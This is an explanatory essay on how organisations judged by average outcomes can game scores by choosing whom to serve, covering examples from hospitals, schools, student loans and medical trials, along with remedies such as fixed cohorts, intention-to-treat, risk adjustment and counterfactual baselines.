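# Fixed cohorts, intention-to-treat, risk adjustment and counterfactual baselines as defences against choosing whom to serve

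## How an average over the people served rewards choosing them

A selection incentive is a gain in score that an organisation can get by changing which people the score counts, without serving any of them better. It arises wherever a regulator, funder or customer judges an organisation by the average result of the people it serves and the organisation can influence who those people are. Hospitals face it through published survival rates, schools through examination tables and job-training agencies through the earnings of their trainees. A machine-learning system judged by its average error over its current users is in a similar position. Regulators, economists and the statisticians who run medical trials have developed four main defences, which differ in what they hold fixed.

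### A clinic and 100 people

Suppose that a clinic faces 100 people with the same complaint. These 100 are the at-risk population, meaning everyone the clinic could serve, whether or not it does. Eighty are easy cases and twenty are hard cases, with the following chances of success:

| | 80 easy cases | 20 hard cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If treated | 90% (72 people) | 40% (8 people) | 80 people |
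| If not treated | 70% (56 people) | 20% (4 people) | 60 people |

If the clinic treats all 100 people, 80 succeed and its average is 80%. If it refuses the 20 hard cases, it serves only the 80 easy ones, of whom 72 succeed, and its average rises to 90%. The easy cases have the same results as before, but only four of the hard cases succeed without treatment, instead of eight with it. Total successes across the 100 people therefore fall from 80 to 76 even though the clinic's average rises.

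Removing anyone whose chance of success is below the current average raises the average, however much that person would have gained from treatment. In this example, treatment adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, whether their case is easy or hard, but the average over the people served doesn't measure that gain. The incentive remains even after the hard cases are gone. Once the average is 90%, removing a patient with an 85% chance raises it further. Anything that stops a real clinic from continuing to remove patients, such as income per patient, a legal duty to admit or the consciences of its staff, comes from outside the score.

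### Cream skimming

Taking on people expected to score well and avoiding the rest is usually called cream skimming. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) sets out the logic for publicly funded job-training centres. Each eligible person has two potential outcomes, earnings without training (Y⁰) and earnings with it (Y¹), and the effect of training is the difference, Y¹ − Y⁰. A centre that wanted to do the most good with its budget would choose trainees and services to maximise the sum of these differences, less costs. A centre judged on its trainees' earnings shortly after the course has a reason to consider only Y¹.

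Heckman and his co-authors note that people use "skimming" in two senses. In the first, a programme skims when it selects people who would have done well without it (high Y⁰). In the second, it skims when it selects people because they will raise its measured performance, whatever their expected long-run benefit. The clinic's easy cases fit both descriptions, but a programme can skim in the second sense without skimming in the first. For example, a patient with appendicitis may die without surgery and will very probably recover with it, so a surgeon who takes that patient both improves the score and does a great deal of good. Choosing people by their expected score is harmful only to the extent that expected score and expected benefit diverge.

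The harm from selection also depends on capacity. The clinic that refuses 20 people loses four successes because it leaves 20 places empty. If it had only 80 places, 76 of the 100 people would succeed whether it filled them with easy cases or a mixture, because treatment adds the same amount to each person's chance of success. Selection would then change who benefited but not the total benefit. A full clinic that chose easy cases would lose successes if hard cases gained more from treatment than easy ones, and add some if they gained less.

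Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, studied the scoring system of the US Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme whose incentive scheme other governments widely copied. They found that centres did respond to the standards, but that the efficiency gains or losses from cream skimming were small. The short-run measures were only weakly related to long-run impacts, and sometimes related in the wrong direction. If scores are a poor guide to who benefits, choosing people by score need not reduce total benefit much compared with choosing them some other way. This is some reassurance about efficiency, but hard-to-place people still lose their turn.

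### Four ways to move the average

When an average changes, an observer who sees only the average cannot tell whether the provider treated the same people differently or treated different people. Ellis and McGuire (1996) faced this problem when studying hospital payment. After a change in reimbursement, a hospital may give a given set of patients more or less care, or it may admit patients who are more or less severely ill, and either response changes its average use of resources. They separated the two effects using panel data on psychiatric discharges under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A provider can change its average in four ways that an outsider without such data could mistake for better service.

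An organisation can refuse to admit people, as the clinic did. The American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that some transplant centres had turned down patients they considered too sick, to protect the share of their patients alive a year after surgery. Federal regulators used that figure to decide which programmes to audit, and programmes that failed an audit could lose their Medicare funding.

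A provider can also push people out after admitting them, when it can see how each person is doing and no longer needs to forecast. A clinic that admits all 100 people and discharges ten of the 20 who are visibly failing, before anyone counts them, scores 80 out of 90, or 89%. Discharging all 20 would raise its score to 100%, which it could never reach with these patients by refusing people at admission. In English schools the practice is called off-rolling. *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?* (Owen, 2019) defines it as taking a pupil off the school roll without a permanent exclusion, when the removal is mainly in the school's interest. This includes pressing parents to withdraw a child. Owen, an adviser at the schools inspectorate Ofsted, wrote that disadvantaged pupils, pupils with special educational needs and pupils with low earlier attainment leave school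 rolls in disproportionate numbers. In research that YouGov (2019) did for Ofsted, most of the teachers felt confident in agreeing that schools off-roll to "fix statistics". Departures alone are weak evidence of off-rolling, since families also move house or choose to teach their children at home, and Ofsted treats an unusual number of departures as a reason to ask questions. Ofsted's definition has since widened to include preventing a pupil from attending normally, according to guidance for governors from The Key, reviewed in September 2026.

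The provider can also choose when a person starts or stops counting towards the average. Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey performed heart transplants on 38 people in 2018, and six of them died within a year, for a one-year survival rate of 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered the rate to 81.6%, against a national figure of about 91.5%. Another patient, Darryl Young, had been in a vegetative state since his operation. In recordings that ProPublica obtained, the programme's director told staff they needed "to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", the date of the next official report, and cautioned them against offering his family palliative care before the first anniversary of the transplant. ProPublica later reported that regulators had found the programme placed patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious category, though the hospital disputed some of the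 findings.

Schools and training agencies can change their measured results by choosing when people are counted. A pupil whom an English school moves from year 11, the examination year, back to year 10 drops out of that summer's results. Under the rule in the Department for Education's *Remove a pupil that has been added back to the data* (2026), the department adds the pupil back the following year and counts the result even if the pupil has left the school. In American job training, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) cite evidence from another chapter of the same volume that agencies timed enrolment, placement and termination in ways consistent with maximising their measured performance. Borden, in *The Challenges of Measuring Performance*, lists "whom and when to count" among the seemingly simple concepts that cause trouble in running such systems. Definitions also tend to change. Courty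 and Marschke describe a loop in which the federal agency sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, and the agency rewrites it, which may allow new gaming.

Finally, the provider can relabel people, which moves them into a different reported group or out of the count. Providers may do this without intending to improve their figures. In April 2017 the body then responsible for English health data told hospitals to record sepsis as the main diagnosis more often. Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*, found that admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 71,400 to 179,760 in a year. Deaths in hospital among these patients fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, but the mix of patients had changed, and it changed differently from one hospital to another. Some hospitals began investigations because their sepsis mortality had risen,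 while others saw a fall that they could credit to a local improvement programme. Atkin and colleagues could not separate any hospital's improvement from changes across the system.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Relabelling people from one group to another can raise the average of both groups. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American humorist that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

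The clinic can reproduce this effect. Suppose the 80 easy cases, who average 90%, consist of 60 people with a 95% chance of success and 20 with a 75% chance. The clinic treats everyone but reports the easy and hard groups separately. If it reclassifies the 20 middling patients as hard, the easy group's average rises from 90% to 95%. The hard group, which had 8 successes among 20 people, now has 23 among 40, so its average rises from 40% to 57.5%. The total is still 80 successes out of 100. Both averages rise whenever the people who move have prospects below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join.

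In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) found this pattern in the records of lung cancer patients. Patients first treated in 1977 had better six-month survival than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964, both overall and within each of the three main stages by which doctors grade a cancer's spread. But the later patients had undergone many new kinds of scan, which revealed small metastases that would once have gone unnoticed and so moved some patients from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. These patients did worse than the others in the good stage but better than the others in the bad one, so moving them raised survival in every stage without changing any individual's outcome.

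Stage migration cannot explain the better survival of the group as a whole, because moving patients between stages does not change the overall rate. Feinstein and colleagues point instead to a "zero-time shift", in which earlier detection means survival is counted from an earlier date. A patient who falls ill and is diagnosed in August and dies in December has survived four months from diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour in May and the patient had still died on the same day, survival would have been seven months, and the patient would have counted as a six-month survivor. When the investigators regrouped both sets of patients by symptoms, which new scanners do not alter, survival was similar.

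Suspected relabelling can therefore be checked against survival in the whole population. *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 people with colorectal cancer, found that survival was better where pathologists had examined more lymph nodes, both within stages and overall. Relabelling alone could not have produced the overall pattern. The issue also arises in current quality scores, since American cancer programmes must sample lymph nodes from a set number of places in at least 80% of eligible lung operations to keep their accreditation. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence behind such rules, including a study of 16,800 patients with no detected spread to the nodes, whose survival rose with the number of nodes examined. That study's investigators attributed the rise to fewer staging errors and not to any effect of the surgery,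 so careful staging, which is good medicine, also makes survival within each stage look better.

### Changing people, and changing who exists

In their pure form, all four moves change only the counting and leave each person's prospects under treatment the same. A provider can also change the people themselves, which is often the purpose of the service. A clinic that turns a hard case into an easy one by treating an underlying illness has earned its higher score. A clinic scored on satisfaction might instead persuade its patients to expect little, which is less welcome. Checking the list of patients would not reveal either change, because the same people are still on it. A fertility service raises a different difficulty, because its work affects which people are born, and nobody can name those people in advance.

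### Selection that nobody intends

A served population can drift towards easy cases even if the provider turns nobody away. Suppose that the condition the clinic treats recurs every year, that each person's chance of success stays the same, and that anyone whose treatment fails does not come back. Of the original 100 people, 72 easy and 8 hard cases return for the second year. The clinic treats them exactly as before, but its expected average rises from 80% to 85%. In the third year it is close to 88%, and hard cases have fallen from a fifth of the patients to fewer than one in twenty.

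Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, build a model on the same assumption. In their model, users of an online service, such as a speech recogniser, stay or leave according to the errors they experience, so a group with a high error rate shrinks while the average over everyone may look fine. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) makes the same assumption for error-prone products and shows that, under some conditions, the gap between groups reinforces itself as the system learns from those who remain.

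Whether badly served people leave has to be checked in each case. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) tested this among drivers on an online platform, where a disparity between minority and other drivers narrowed as they gained reviews. The narrowing could have been an illusion if the worst-treated minority drivers had quit. New drivers of all kinds were more likely to quit, but the study found no evidence that new minority drivers did so more often than other newcomers. People also leave for reasons unrelated to quality, and an average over those who remain can still mislead. On Reddit, *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that 70.5% of the users in its data appeared in only one period, and that the minority who stayed looked little like the wider population.

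### What the four remedies hold fixed

A fixed cohort is a list of people set before the work begins, all of whom stay in the denominator. Intention-to-treat, a rule from medical trials, counts each person in the group to which they were assigned, whatever happened afterwards. Risk adjustment lets the served population vary but corrects the score for the results expected of the people in it, using a fixed standard for each kind of person. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without the provider's involvement.

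## The case for naming the people in advance

A clinic gains nothing by refusing people if their results stay in its average. Suppose a health authority lists the 100 people with the complaint before treatment begins and later records how each fared, treated or not. If the clinic refuses the 20 hard cases, the authority still counts them, and the clinic's score falls from 80% to 76% instead of rising to 90%.

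The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With N people on the list, and Y⁰ and Y¹ again standing for a person's results without and with treatment:

score = (1/N) × [sum of Y⁰ over everyone listed + sum of (Y¹ − Y⁰) over everyone treated]

The first sum is what would happen if the clinic closed, and the clinic cannot change it by choosing its patients. It can change only the second sum, which is the total benefit of its treatment. In the model of Heckman and his co-authors, a job-training centre that wanted to do the most good would maximise this same total, leaving costs aside. A clinic with only 80 places would get its best score by giving them to the people who gain most. The authority never has to estimate how a patient would have fared without treatment, because it only counts results.

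A fixed list also blocks the other ways of moving the average. If the clinic discharges all 20 failing patients, it still scores 80 out of 100, whereas it would have scored 100% if only the remaining patients counted. Reclassifying patients from easy to hard leaves the total unchanged, and an authority that fixes the labels along with the names protects the subgroup figures too. This works only if someone other than the clinic writes the list, nobody leaves it, and the authority can find everyone on it at a date set in advance. The two large American schemes described below each relax at least one of these conditions, and schools have exploited the gaps.

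### The US four-year graduation rate

Before the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law that attached sanctions to school results, American states calculated graduation rates in several ways. According to *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2020), thirty states divided the year's graduates by the sum of those graduates and the recorded dropouts from the same class. A student who left without a dropout record was omitted from the calculation, and state agencies could not check the reasons schools gave for departures. Federal statisticians also published a cruder rate, which divided diplomas by the average enrolment of the same class in its earlier grades. This rate ignored why students left, so schools could not distort its denominator by miscoding departures, but it also could not distinguish a dropout from a student whose family had moved.

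State governors then agreed a compact on a common formula. It left several details to the states, so the formula still varied, and most states chose not to use it for federal accountability, as All4Ed (2013), an education advocacy group, recounts. In October 2008 the federal government imposed a single measure through a regulation, U.S. Department of Education's *Title I—Improving the Academic Achievement of the Disadvantaged* (2008). States had to report the new rate from the 2010–11 school year, and Congress wrote a similar definition into law in 2015:

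four-year adjusted cohort graduation rate = students in the cohort who earn a regular diploma within four years ÷ (first-time ninth-graders + students who join later − students who leave for a permitted reason)

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* sets out the current rules. The list begins with everyone who is in ninth grade for the first time, usually at about 14, and enrolled by the date of the annual enrolment count. The school adds anyone who later joins that class. It may remove only students who have died, emigrated, gone to a prison or juvenile facility, or transferred to another school or programme that is expected to lead to a regular diploma (or, for some students with severe cognitive disabilities, an alternate one). For a transfer, the school needs documents from the receiving school or programme. Without them, the student stays in the denominator, as does anyone who repeats a grade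 or leaves to study for an equivalency certificate, which does not count as a diploma. The count closes after the summer session that follows the fourth year.

Suppose 200 students start ninth grade, 20 join later and 30 leave with the required paperwork. The denominator is 190, and if 152 of them graduate, the rate is 80%. If the school also records ten dropouts as transfers, the denominator falls to 180 and the rate rises to 84%.

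Some states also list children whom a school expected but who never arrived. Florida counts such a student as a dropout if the reason is unknown, according to its Department of Education's *2024-25 Information Guide for the 4-Year Graduation Rate Cohort*.

### Students who leave the list

In this scheme the school records the departures that determine its own score. The U.S. Department of Education's Office of Inspector General tested such records for *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates in California* (2018). It drew random samples of students removed from the 2013–14 cohort by the state's largest school district, largest county office of education and largest directly funded charter school. Of the 110 removals sampled, 64 lacked the documents that federal rules required, including 22 of the 27 at the county office.

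California's education department rightly replied that missing papers do not prove that a student dropped out. It also objected that three local bodies were a thin basis for a finding about the whole state. But the auditors' second finding came from the state's complete records. California had removed 42,352 students from the cohort, and a quarter of them (10,543) had gone to adult education or community college, which were not permitted reasons for removal. The state had also counted 1,849 people with alternative credentials as graduates. Each error raised the reported rate of 81.0%, and correcting both would have lowered it by about two percentage points, mostly by returning the removed students to the denominator. California replied that it had followed the federal guidance in good faith and that its own law treats holders of those credentials as high school graduates.

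The auditors also selected 24 students who had been taking classes after the August cut-off. They found that the Los Angeles district had given 12 of them graduation dates in May or June, before they had met the requirements.

In its *2025–26 Adjusted Cohort Graduation Rate Program Instrument*, the California Department of Education now tells districts to keep written proof of each removal for six years. But one district lacked proper documents for 14 of 60 removed students, according to a May 2026 audit finding reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1213765 (2025-002)* (2026). The district's auditors had reported the same problem before.

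Harris and colleagues studied how much these exits inflate graduation rates in Louisiana. The state finds it hardest to verify moves out of state, to private schools and to home schooling, which together made up 11.3% of all exits, including graduations. A state audit could not confirm large numbers of these moves, and some education leaders told the researchers they were concerned that schools were having families fill in the simple home-schooling form for students who were really dropping out. Even so, accountability pressure had only a very small effect on the use of these codes compared with the rise in graduation rates. Miscoding could not explain the national trend, though it could distort the figure for a single school or district.

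### Easier diplomas

A school that cannot remove students from its cohort can still lower the standard for success. A fixed cohort does not prevent this, because the school can do it without choosing whom to serve.

There was reason to suspect that this had happened. Between 2000 and 2016 the graduation rate based on schools' own data rose by 18 percentage points, while a similar measure from household surveys, which carried no sanctions, rose by about ten. The two are not quite comparable, because the surveys count equivalency certificates, which became less common over the period. Harris and colleagues looked for more direct signs of lower standards. If schools had just been handing out diplomas, rates should have risen most in states without a graduation exam, but they rose slightly more in states that had one. In Louisiana, schools under threat of sanctions did make more use of "credit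 recovery", in which students who have failed a course earn the credit some other way, often online, but the increase was far too small to account for the rise in graduation. The researchers concluded that schools had gamed the measure to some extent, but that much of the improvement was real.

Their national comparison of districts stops in 2010, just as the cohort rate became compulsory, so it is better evidence about pressure to raise graduation rates than about the fixed list itself. Gewertz (2017), in *Record U.S. Graduation Rate Not Seen as Inflated*, reported a study of the later period that reached a similar conclusion. The study concluded that weaker requirements, calculation errors and pushing out unsuccessful students may have raised rates in a few states, but were not common enough to inflate the national rate of 83.2%.

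During the pandemic New York exempted students from its Regents exams, which they normally have to pass to graduate. After the exemptions ended, the state's graduation rate fell from 87% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, and the rate among students still learning English fell from 65% to 50%, according to EdTrust-New York's *The Readiness Question* (2026). EdTrust is an advocacy group that opposes the state's plan to drop the exams as a graduation requirement. The class of 2025 had also lost schooling to the pandemic, so the end of the exemptions may not explain the whole fall. But a 15-point drop in the group that had benefited most from the exemptions is hard to attribute to teaching alone. *More high schoolers are taking credit recovery post-pandemic* (Altavena, 2026) reports that enrolment in credit recovery grew by 13% nationwide in the years after the pandemic.

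### Student loans and the measurement window

The American student-loan system judges colleges on a list of borrowers that they find hard to edit. For each college, the Department of Education takes everyone who begins repaying federal loans in a given fiscal year and calculates the share who default within three years, known as the cohort default rate. A college generally loses access to federal loans if the rate exceeds 40% in one year, and to loans and grants if it is 30% or more for three years running. The department uses its own national database, so a college cannot remove a defaulter from the count by recording them as a transfer.

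A college can still influence when a default happens. A loan is in default once payments are 360 days overdue. Borrowers in difficulty can ask for forbearance, which postpones their payments while interest keeps building, and the formula treats them as repaying on time. Someone who spends the first 25 months in forbearance and then never pays anything cannot reach 360 days overdue until the 37th month, after the count has closed. The borrower never enters a later cohort either, so the default doesn't count against any college.

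The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, investigated this in *Federal Student Loans* (2018). Some colleges had hired consultants to keep their default rates down. The GAO examined nine of these firms and found that five, serving about 800 colleges, had encouraged forbearance when another option, such as a repayment plan tied to income, might have suited the borrower better. Four of them sent borrowers who had fallen behind a forbearance application and no other form. One had offered gift cards. Eight of the nine had no client paying them to contact overdue borrowers after the three years were up.

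Among borrowers who started repaying in 2013, 20% spent at least 18 months in forbearance, up from 10% in the 2009 cohort. Of the 2013 borrowers who spent that long in forbearance, 1.7% defaulted within the three-year window and 9.4% defaulted in the following year. On a typical debt of $30,000, three years of forbearance added $6,742 in interest. At the 364 colleges whose default rates had fallen most, the share of borrowers in long forbearance doubled and the share paying down their debt halved. The 2007–09 recession probably explains some of the increase in forbearance, but not why defaults came mostly after the three-year window.

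The GAO also recalculated the default rates without the borrowers who had spent 18 months or more in forbearance and had not defaulted in time to count. In the official figures, 35 colleges had rates of 30% or more, and the recalculation would have added another 265. This somewhat overstates the effect of forbearance, because removing people who did not default automatically raises the rate. A college with 20 defaulters among 100 borrowers, for example, goes from 20% to 33% if 40 of the others are left out. The auditors acknowledged that nobody can know how many of these borrowers would have defaulted within three years if they had not postponed their payments.

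Congress had extended the window from two years to three, beginning with the 2009 cohort, so that third-year defaults counted in the score. A college that wanted to hide a default then had to keep the borrower in forbearance for longer, which cost the borrower more. The
change did not stop the gaming, and the doubling of long forbearance came in the five cohorts after it. The problem had also existed under the two-year window. According to GAO's 1999 report *Student Loans*, excluding borrowers who had postponed payments would have raised the number of colleges above the 25% threshold then in force from 352 to 533.

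The 1999 report suggested leaving such borrowers out until they resumed payments, then placing them in a later cohort. This would keep their defaults from disappearing, but it would also let a college influence which year's score a borrower counted towards. Another repair is to measure repayment instead of default, by counting only borrowers who have paid off at least a dollar of the original sum. Forbearance doesn't help a college on that measure. But some people on income-based plans pay less than the interest they owe, so a college could score lower for steering struggling borrowers to the plan that suits them best.

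### Income per natural

Economists have applied the same idea to countries. A country's average income normally covers the people who live there, so migration changes the average by changing who is counted. In *Income per Natural*, Clemens and Pritchett (2008) proposed averaging the incomes of everyone born in the country, wherever they now live.

In a hypothetical country of ten people, five earn $10,000 a year and five earn $2,000, for an average of $6,000. One of the higher earners moves to a country where the average is $40,000 and earns $20,000. The average among those who remain falls to $5,556, and the average in the new country falls slightly, even though the migrant's income has doubled and nobody else's has changed. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon in reverse. Income per natural, the average over the ten people born in the country, rises from $6,000 to $7,000 because the migrant's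 $10,000 gain is spread over all ten. Moving affects this measure only by changing what people earn.

Almost 43 million people live in a group of countries whose income per natural is collectively 50% higher than their output per resident, according to a passage from Clemens and Pritchett's paper quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Income Per Natural*. For 1.1 billion people the gap is more than 10%. Clemens and Pritchett prefer income per natural because "people, not patches of Earth, have well-being", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *People Develop, Not Places*.

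Birthplace is a good criterion for a list because nobody can change it afterwards. But income per natural would be a flawed score for a government, because it would credit the home country with wages earned abroad.

### What a fixed list costs

With a fixed cohort, someone has to track the people who leave. The health authority needs results for patients the clinic never treated, and Clemens and Pritchett say income per resident is the dominant measure partly because statistics on anyone else are costly to gather. The graduation rule avoids most of this expense by counting an unconfirmed departure as a failure, which also removes any reward for losing touch with students. But a school with many mobile families may lose points for documents it cannot obtain, and the rule gives schools a reason to get a signed form even if it is false. Tracking is most reliable where an outside body already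 holds the results, as the government does for its own loans.

A clinic with a fixed list also loses points for people it could not have helped, such as a patient who moves away in the first week. Its score still depends on who is on the list. A clinic whose list has 60 easy and 40 hard cases scores 70% if it treats everyone, ten points below an equally good clinic with the original list. It can't raise its score by refusing patients, but it could still close and reopen in an area with easier cases.

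The usual answer to this unfairness is to let people leave the list for good reasons, but that restores some of the incentive to select, even if every document is honest. A school that persuades a struggling student to transfer can get genuine papers from the new school, since they show only where the student went and not whose idea it was. A statewide rate is safer because a student who changes schools within the state is still counted. Permitted reasons also tend to accumulate. The regulation in force for California's 2013–14 cohort listed transfer, emigration and death, and the 2015 law added prison and juvenile facilities. The addition may be fair to a school that no longer teaches the student, but it also removes from the school's rate some of the young people it has served worst.

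A strictly fixed list gives no credit for helping newcomers. If a 101st patient arrives after the authority has closed the list, treating that patient takes the clinic's time away from the patients on it. The graduation rate solves this by adding students who join the class later, but this gives the receiving school a reason to turn some of them away. A student who arrives in the final year with a 30% chance of graduating on time will probably lower the average of a school that graduates 80%, however well the school teaches. The receiving school is also held fully responsible for the student's result, even though three years at another school did much to produce it.

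Deadlines create a similar problem. Once a student can no longer finish by the fourth summer, the four-year rate gives the school no reason to keep helping. The law therefore also defines an extended rate that counts diplomas earned a year or more later. But the law also requires states to identify high schools that fail to graduate a third or more of their students, and Education Week (2017) pointed out that counting students who take five or six years could let schools avoid being identified. The Obama administration had written a rule to prevent this by requiring the four-year rate. A longer window rewards schools for continuing to help students who need more time, but it also makes schools that graduate few students on time look better, and it delays the results.

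Finally, any list goes out of date, because it omits everyone who has since been born, moved in or fallen ill. The common solution is a rolling cohort, with a new list every year, and both American schemes work this way. Rolling lists need a rule to keep people from being moved from one year's list to the next. In California, the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General found that 15 of 358 sampled students were on the wrong year's list. Schools had promoted them and later moved them back to ninth grade, and the state's system had recorded them as new starters. Most of those who stayed in the count did not graduate, so the error probably did not improve the graduation rate, but schools could use the same loophole to postpone a bad result. Job-training agencies exploited a similar loophole when they chose the dates on which trainees enrolled and left.

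Each new list also gives the organisation another chance to influence who goes on it. A college cannot remove a borrower from its default rate, but it can decide whom to admit, and a selective high school can choose its students before ninth grade begins. The list protects only the people already on it. To protect applicants as well, the outside body has to count people from the moment it assigns them to be served, before the organisation chooses among them.

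## The case for counting everyone who was assigned

Medical trials use a rule of this kind called intention-to-treat. Investigators report each participant's results under the group originally assigned, even if the participant never started the treatment, stopped it or switched to another.

Statisticians developed the rule to protect comparisons. Random assignment makes two groups of patients alike apart from chance differences, but they stay alike only if nobody drops out of either group for a reason connected with the treatment. Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues (2023) trace the rule's history in the two-part *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received*. Joseph Bell was an early user, in a trial of a whooping cough vaccine that he began in Virginia in 1936. Families could refuse the vaccine or get it elsewhere, and Bell saw no way to compare only the vaccinated with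 only the unvaccinated without destroying the randomness of the groups, so he compared the children as he had assigned them.

At a conference in Vienna in 1959, the statistician Peter Armitage illustrated the danger with the example of a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. Surgeons will find that some of their patients have inoperable tumours, but similar patients in the radiotherapy group will go unidentified. Dropping the inoperable patients would therefore remove the worst cases from the surgery group only. Two years later, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote in his textbook that investigators may have to keep such patients and measure "the intention to treat in a given way rather than the actual treatment".

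### How a useless drug can look effective

Suppose investigators give a drug to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. Each group contains 80 sturdy people, of whom 10% will die within the year, and 20 frail people, of whom 60% will die. The drug doesn't affect survival, so 20 people die in each group. But it causes nausea, and the 20 frail people in the drug group stop taking it.

| Analysis | Deaths on the drug | Deaths without it |
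|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Leave out the 20 who stopped | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Move the 20 who stopped to the other group | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 120 (27%) |

Leaving out the people who stopped taking the drug makes it appear to halve the death rate. Moving them to the untreated group makes the error worse, although it may seem fairer because they were not taking the drug.

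Chalmers and colleagues describe the same pattern in a real trial of coronary bypass surgery. Within two years, 7.8% of the patients assigned to medicine and 5.3% of those assigned to surgery had died, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.17). Grouping patients by the treatment they received widened the gap to 9.5% against 4.1% (p = 0.003). Most of the change came from 26 patients who were assigned to surgery but did not have it. Six of them (23%) died, and the regrouping counted those deaths in the medicine group.

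Patients who take their pills also differ from those who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate, about a third of the patients took less than 80% of their medication. Five-year mortality was 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, and the investigators wondered whether poor adherence had hidden a real benefit. But patients who took their pills reliably survived better on placebo as well as on clofibrate. The placebo could hardly have caused that difference, so these patients must have been more likely to survive anyway.

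### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

A dispute over nine deaths greatly strengthened support for the rule. In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy gave either sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane, or a placebo to more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack. It reported 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on the drug, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

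Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, a talk by the official who reviewed the trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained that the count left out nine people, one on placebo and eight on the drug, whom the organisers had removed from the trial after they died. Three had not taken their pills, and the other six had not met the entry rules, for example because they joined too long after their heart attack. With these people restored, there were 63 deaths on placebo and 51 on the drug, and the difference was no longer close to significant (p > 0.2). If the removals had been unrelated to treatment, there would have been only about a 4% chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one.

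Defenders of the trial's approach argued that people who should not have been in a trial, or who never took the drug, tell investigators little about whether it works and dilute any effect it has. Temple objected mainly to the timing of the exclusions. An exclusion does little harm if someone who doesn't know the patient's treatment makes it before anything has happened to the patient. In this trial the exclusions followed the deaths, and the FDA never learned whether the people reviewing the deaths knew which treatment each patient had taken.

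The company's most striking claim was that only 6 patients on the drug had died suddenly in the first six months, compared with 24 on placebo. Temple checked about half of all the deaths in the trial and found that the organisers had tended to classify deaths on placebo as sudden and similar deaths on the drug as something else. Those corrections alone changed the figures to 11 on the drug and 18 on placebo. Temple's own review was not blind either, and the FDA concluded only that the classification was unreliable. It refused approval in April 1980, although its advisory committee had recommended the drug. Intention-to-treat would have counted every patient but would not have prevented this relabelling. That is one reason regulators came to prefer total deaths to deaths from a particular cause.

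### Who controls the assignment

A fixed cohort is defined by a list of names, whereas intention-to-treat counts everyone who is assigned. This makes newcomers easier to include, because a patient who arrives mid-year is counted once assigned. But intention-to-treat protects against choosing whom to serve only to the extent that assignment is controlled.

In a well-run trial, nobody can choose which patients get which treatment. The British Medical Research Council's streptomycin trial of the 1940s hid the random sequence from the doctors enrolling patients, so that they could not save a promising patient for the new drug. A trial also has a comparison group, so if investigators enrol only easy cases, both groups become easier and the difference between them still measures the effect of the treatment on those people. A clinic's average has no comparison group, so the clinic can improve it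 by choosing easier patients.

Suppose the health authority counts everyone from the day the clinic accepts them. Discharging failing patients no longer helps the clinic's score, but accepting only the 80 easy cases still does. If the authority refers all 100 people and counts them from referral, refusing the hard cases lowers the score, as it would with a fixed list.

### Dilution and the choice of question

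The main objection to intention-to-treat is that it measures the effect of offering a treatment, when patients often want to know the effect of taking it. If nobody in the comparison group gets the treatment, and the offer does nothing for people who don't take it up, then:

effect of assignment = share of people who take the treatment × average effect on those who take it

A drug that lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in those who take it will appear to lower it by 5 points if half the group never starts. An investigator can recover the 10 points by dividing 5 by one half, the share of the group who took the drug. Unlike dropping the non-takers, this calculation keeps the randomised groups intact, but it fails if the offer affects people's health other than by getting them to take the drug.

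Regulators have often accepted dilution for the sake of caution, since it makes a useless drug less likely to pass. Lewis and Machin (1993) pointed out in *Intention to treat* that dilution makes such a drug more likely to pass when a trial is meant to show that two treatments are equally good. If every patient in both groups gave up the assigned treatment and took the same standard drug, the two groups would do equally well however different the original treatments were. Dilution can also hide a drug's side effects.

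The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, took up the problem in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. Trialists must specify it in advance, including how they will treat "intercurrent events", such as stopping a drug or adding another. ICH describes five strategies, which for a painkiller that makes some patients too nauseous to continue would lead to different questions:

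| Strategy | Question about the painkiller |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does prescribing it reduce pain, whether or not patients keep taking it? |
| Hypothetical | How much would it reduce pain if, say, no other painkiller were available to those who stop? |
| Composite | How many more patients get relief, if stopping because of nausea counts as failure? |
| While on treatment | How much does it reduce pain up to the day a patient stops? |
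| Principal stratum | How much does it reduce pain in the kind of patient who can tolerate it? |

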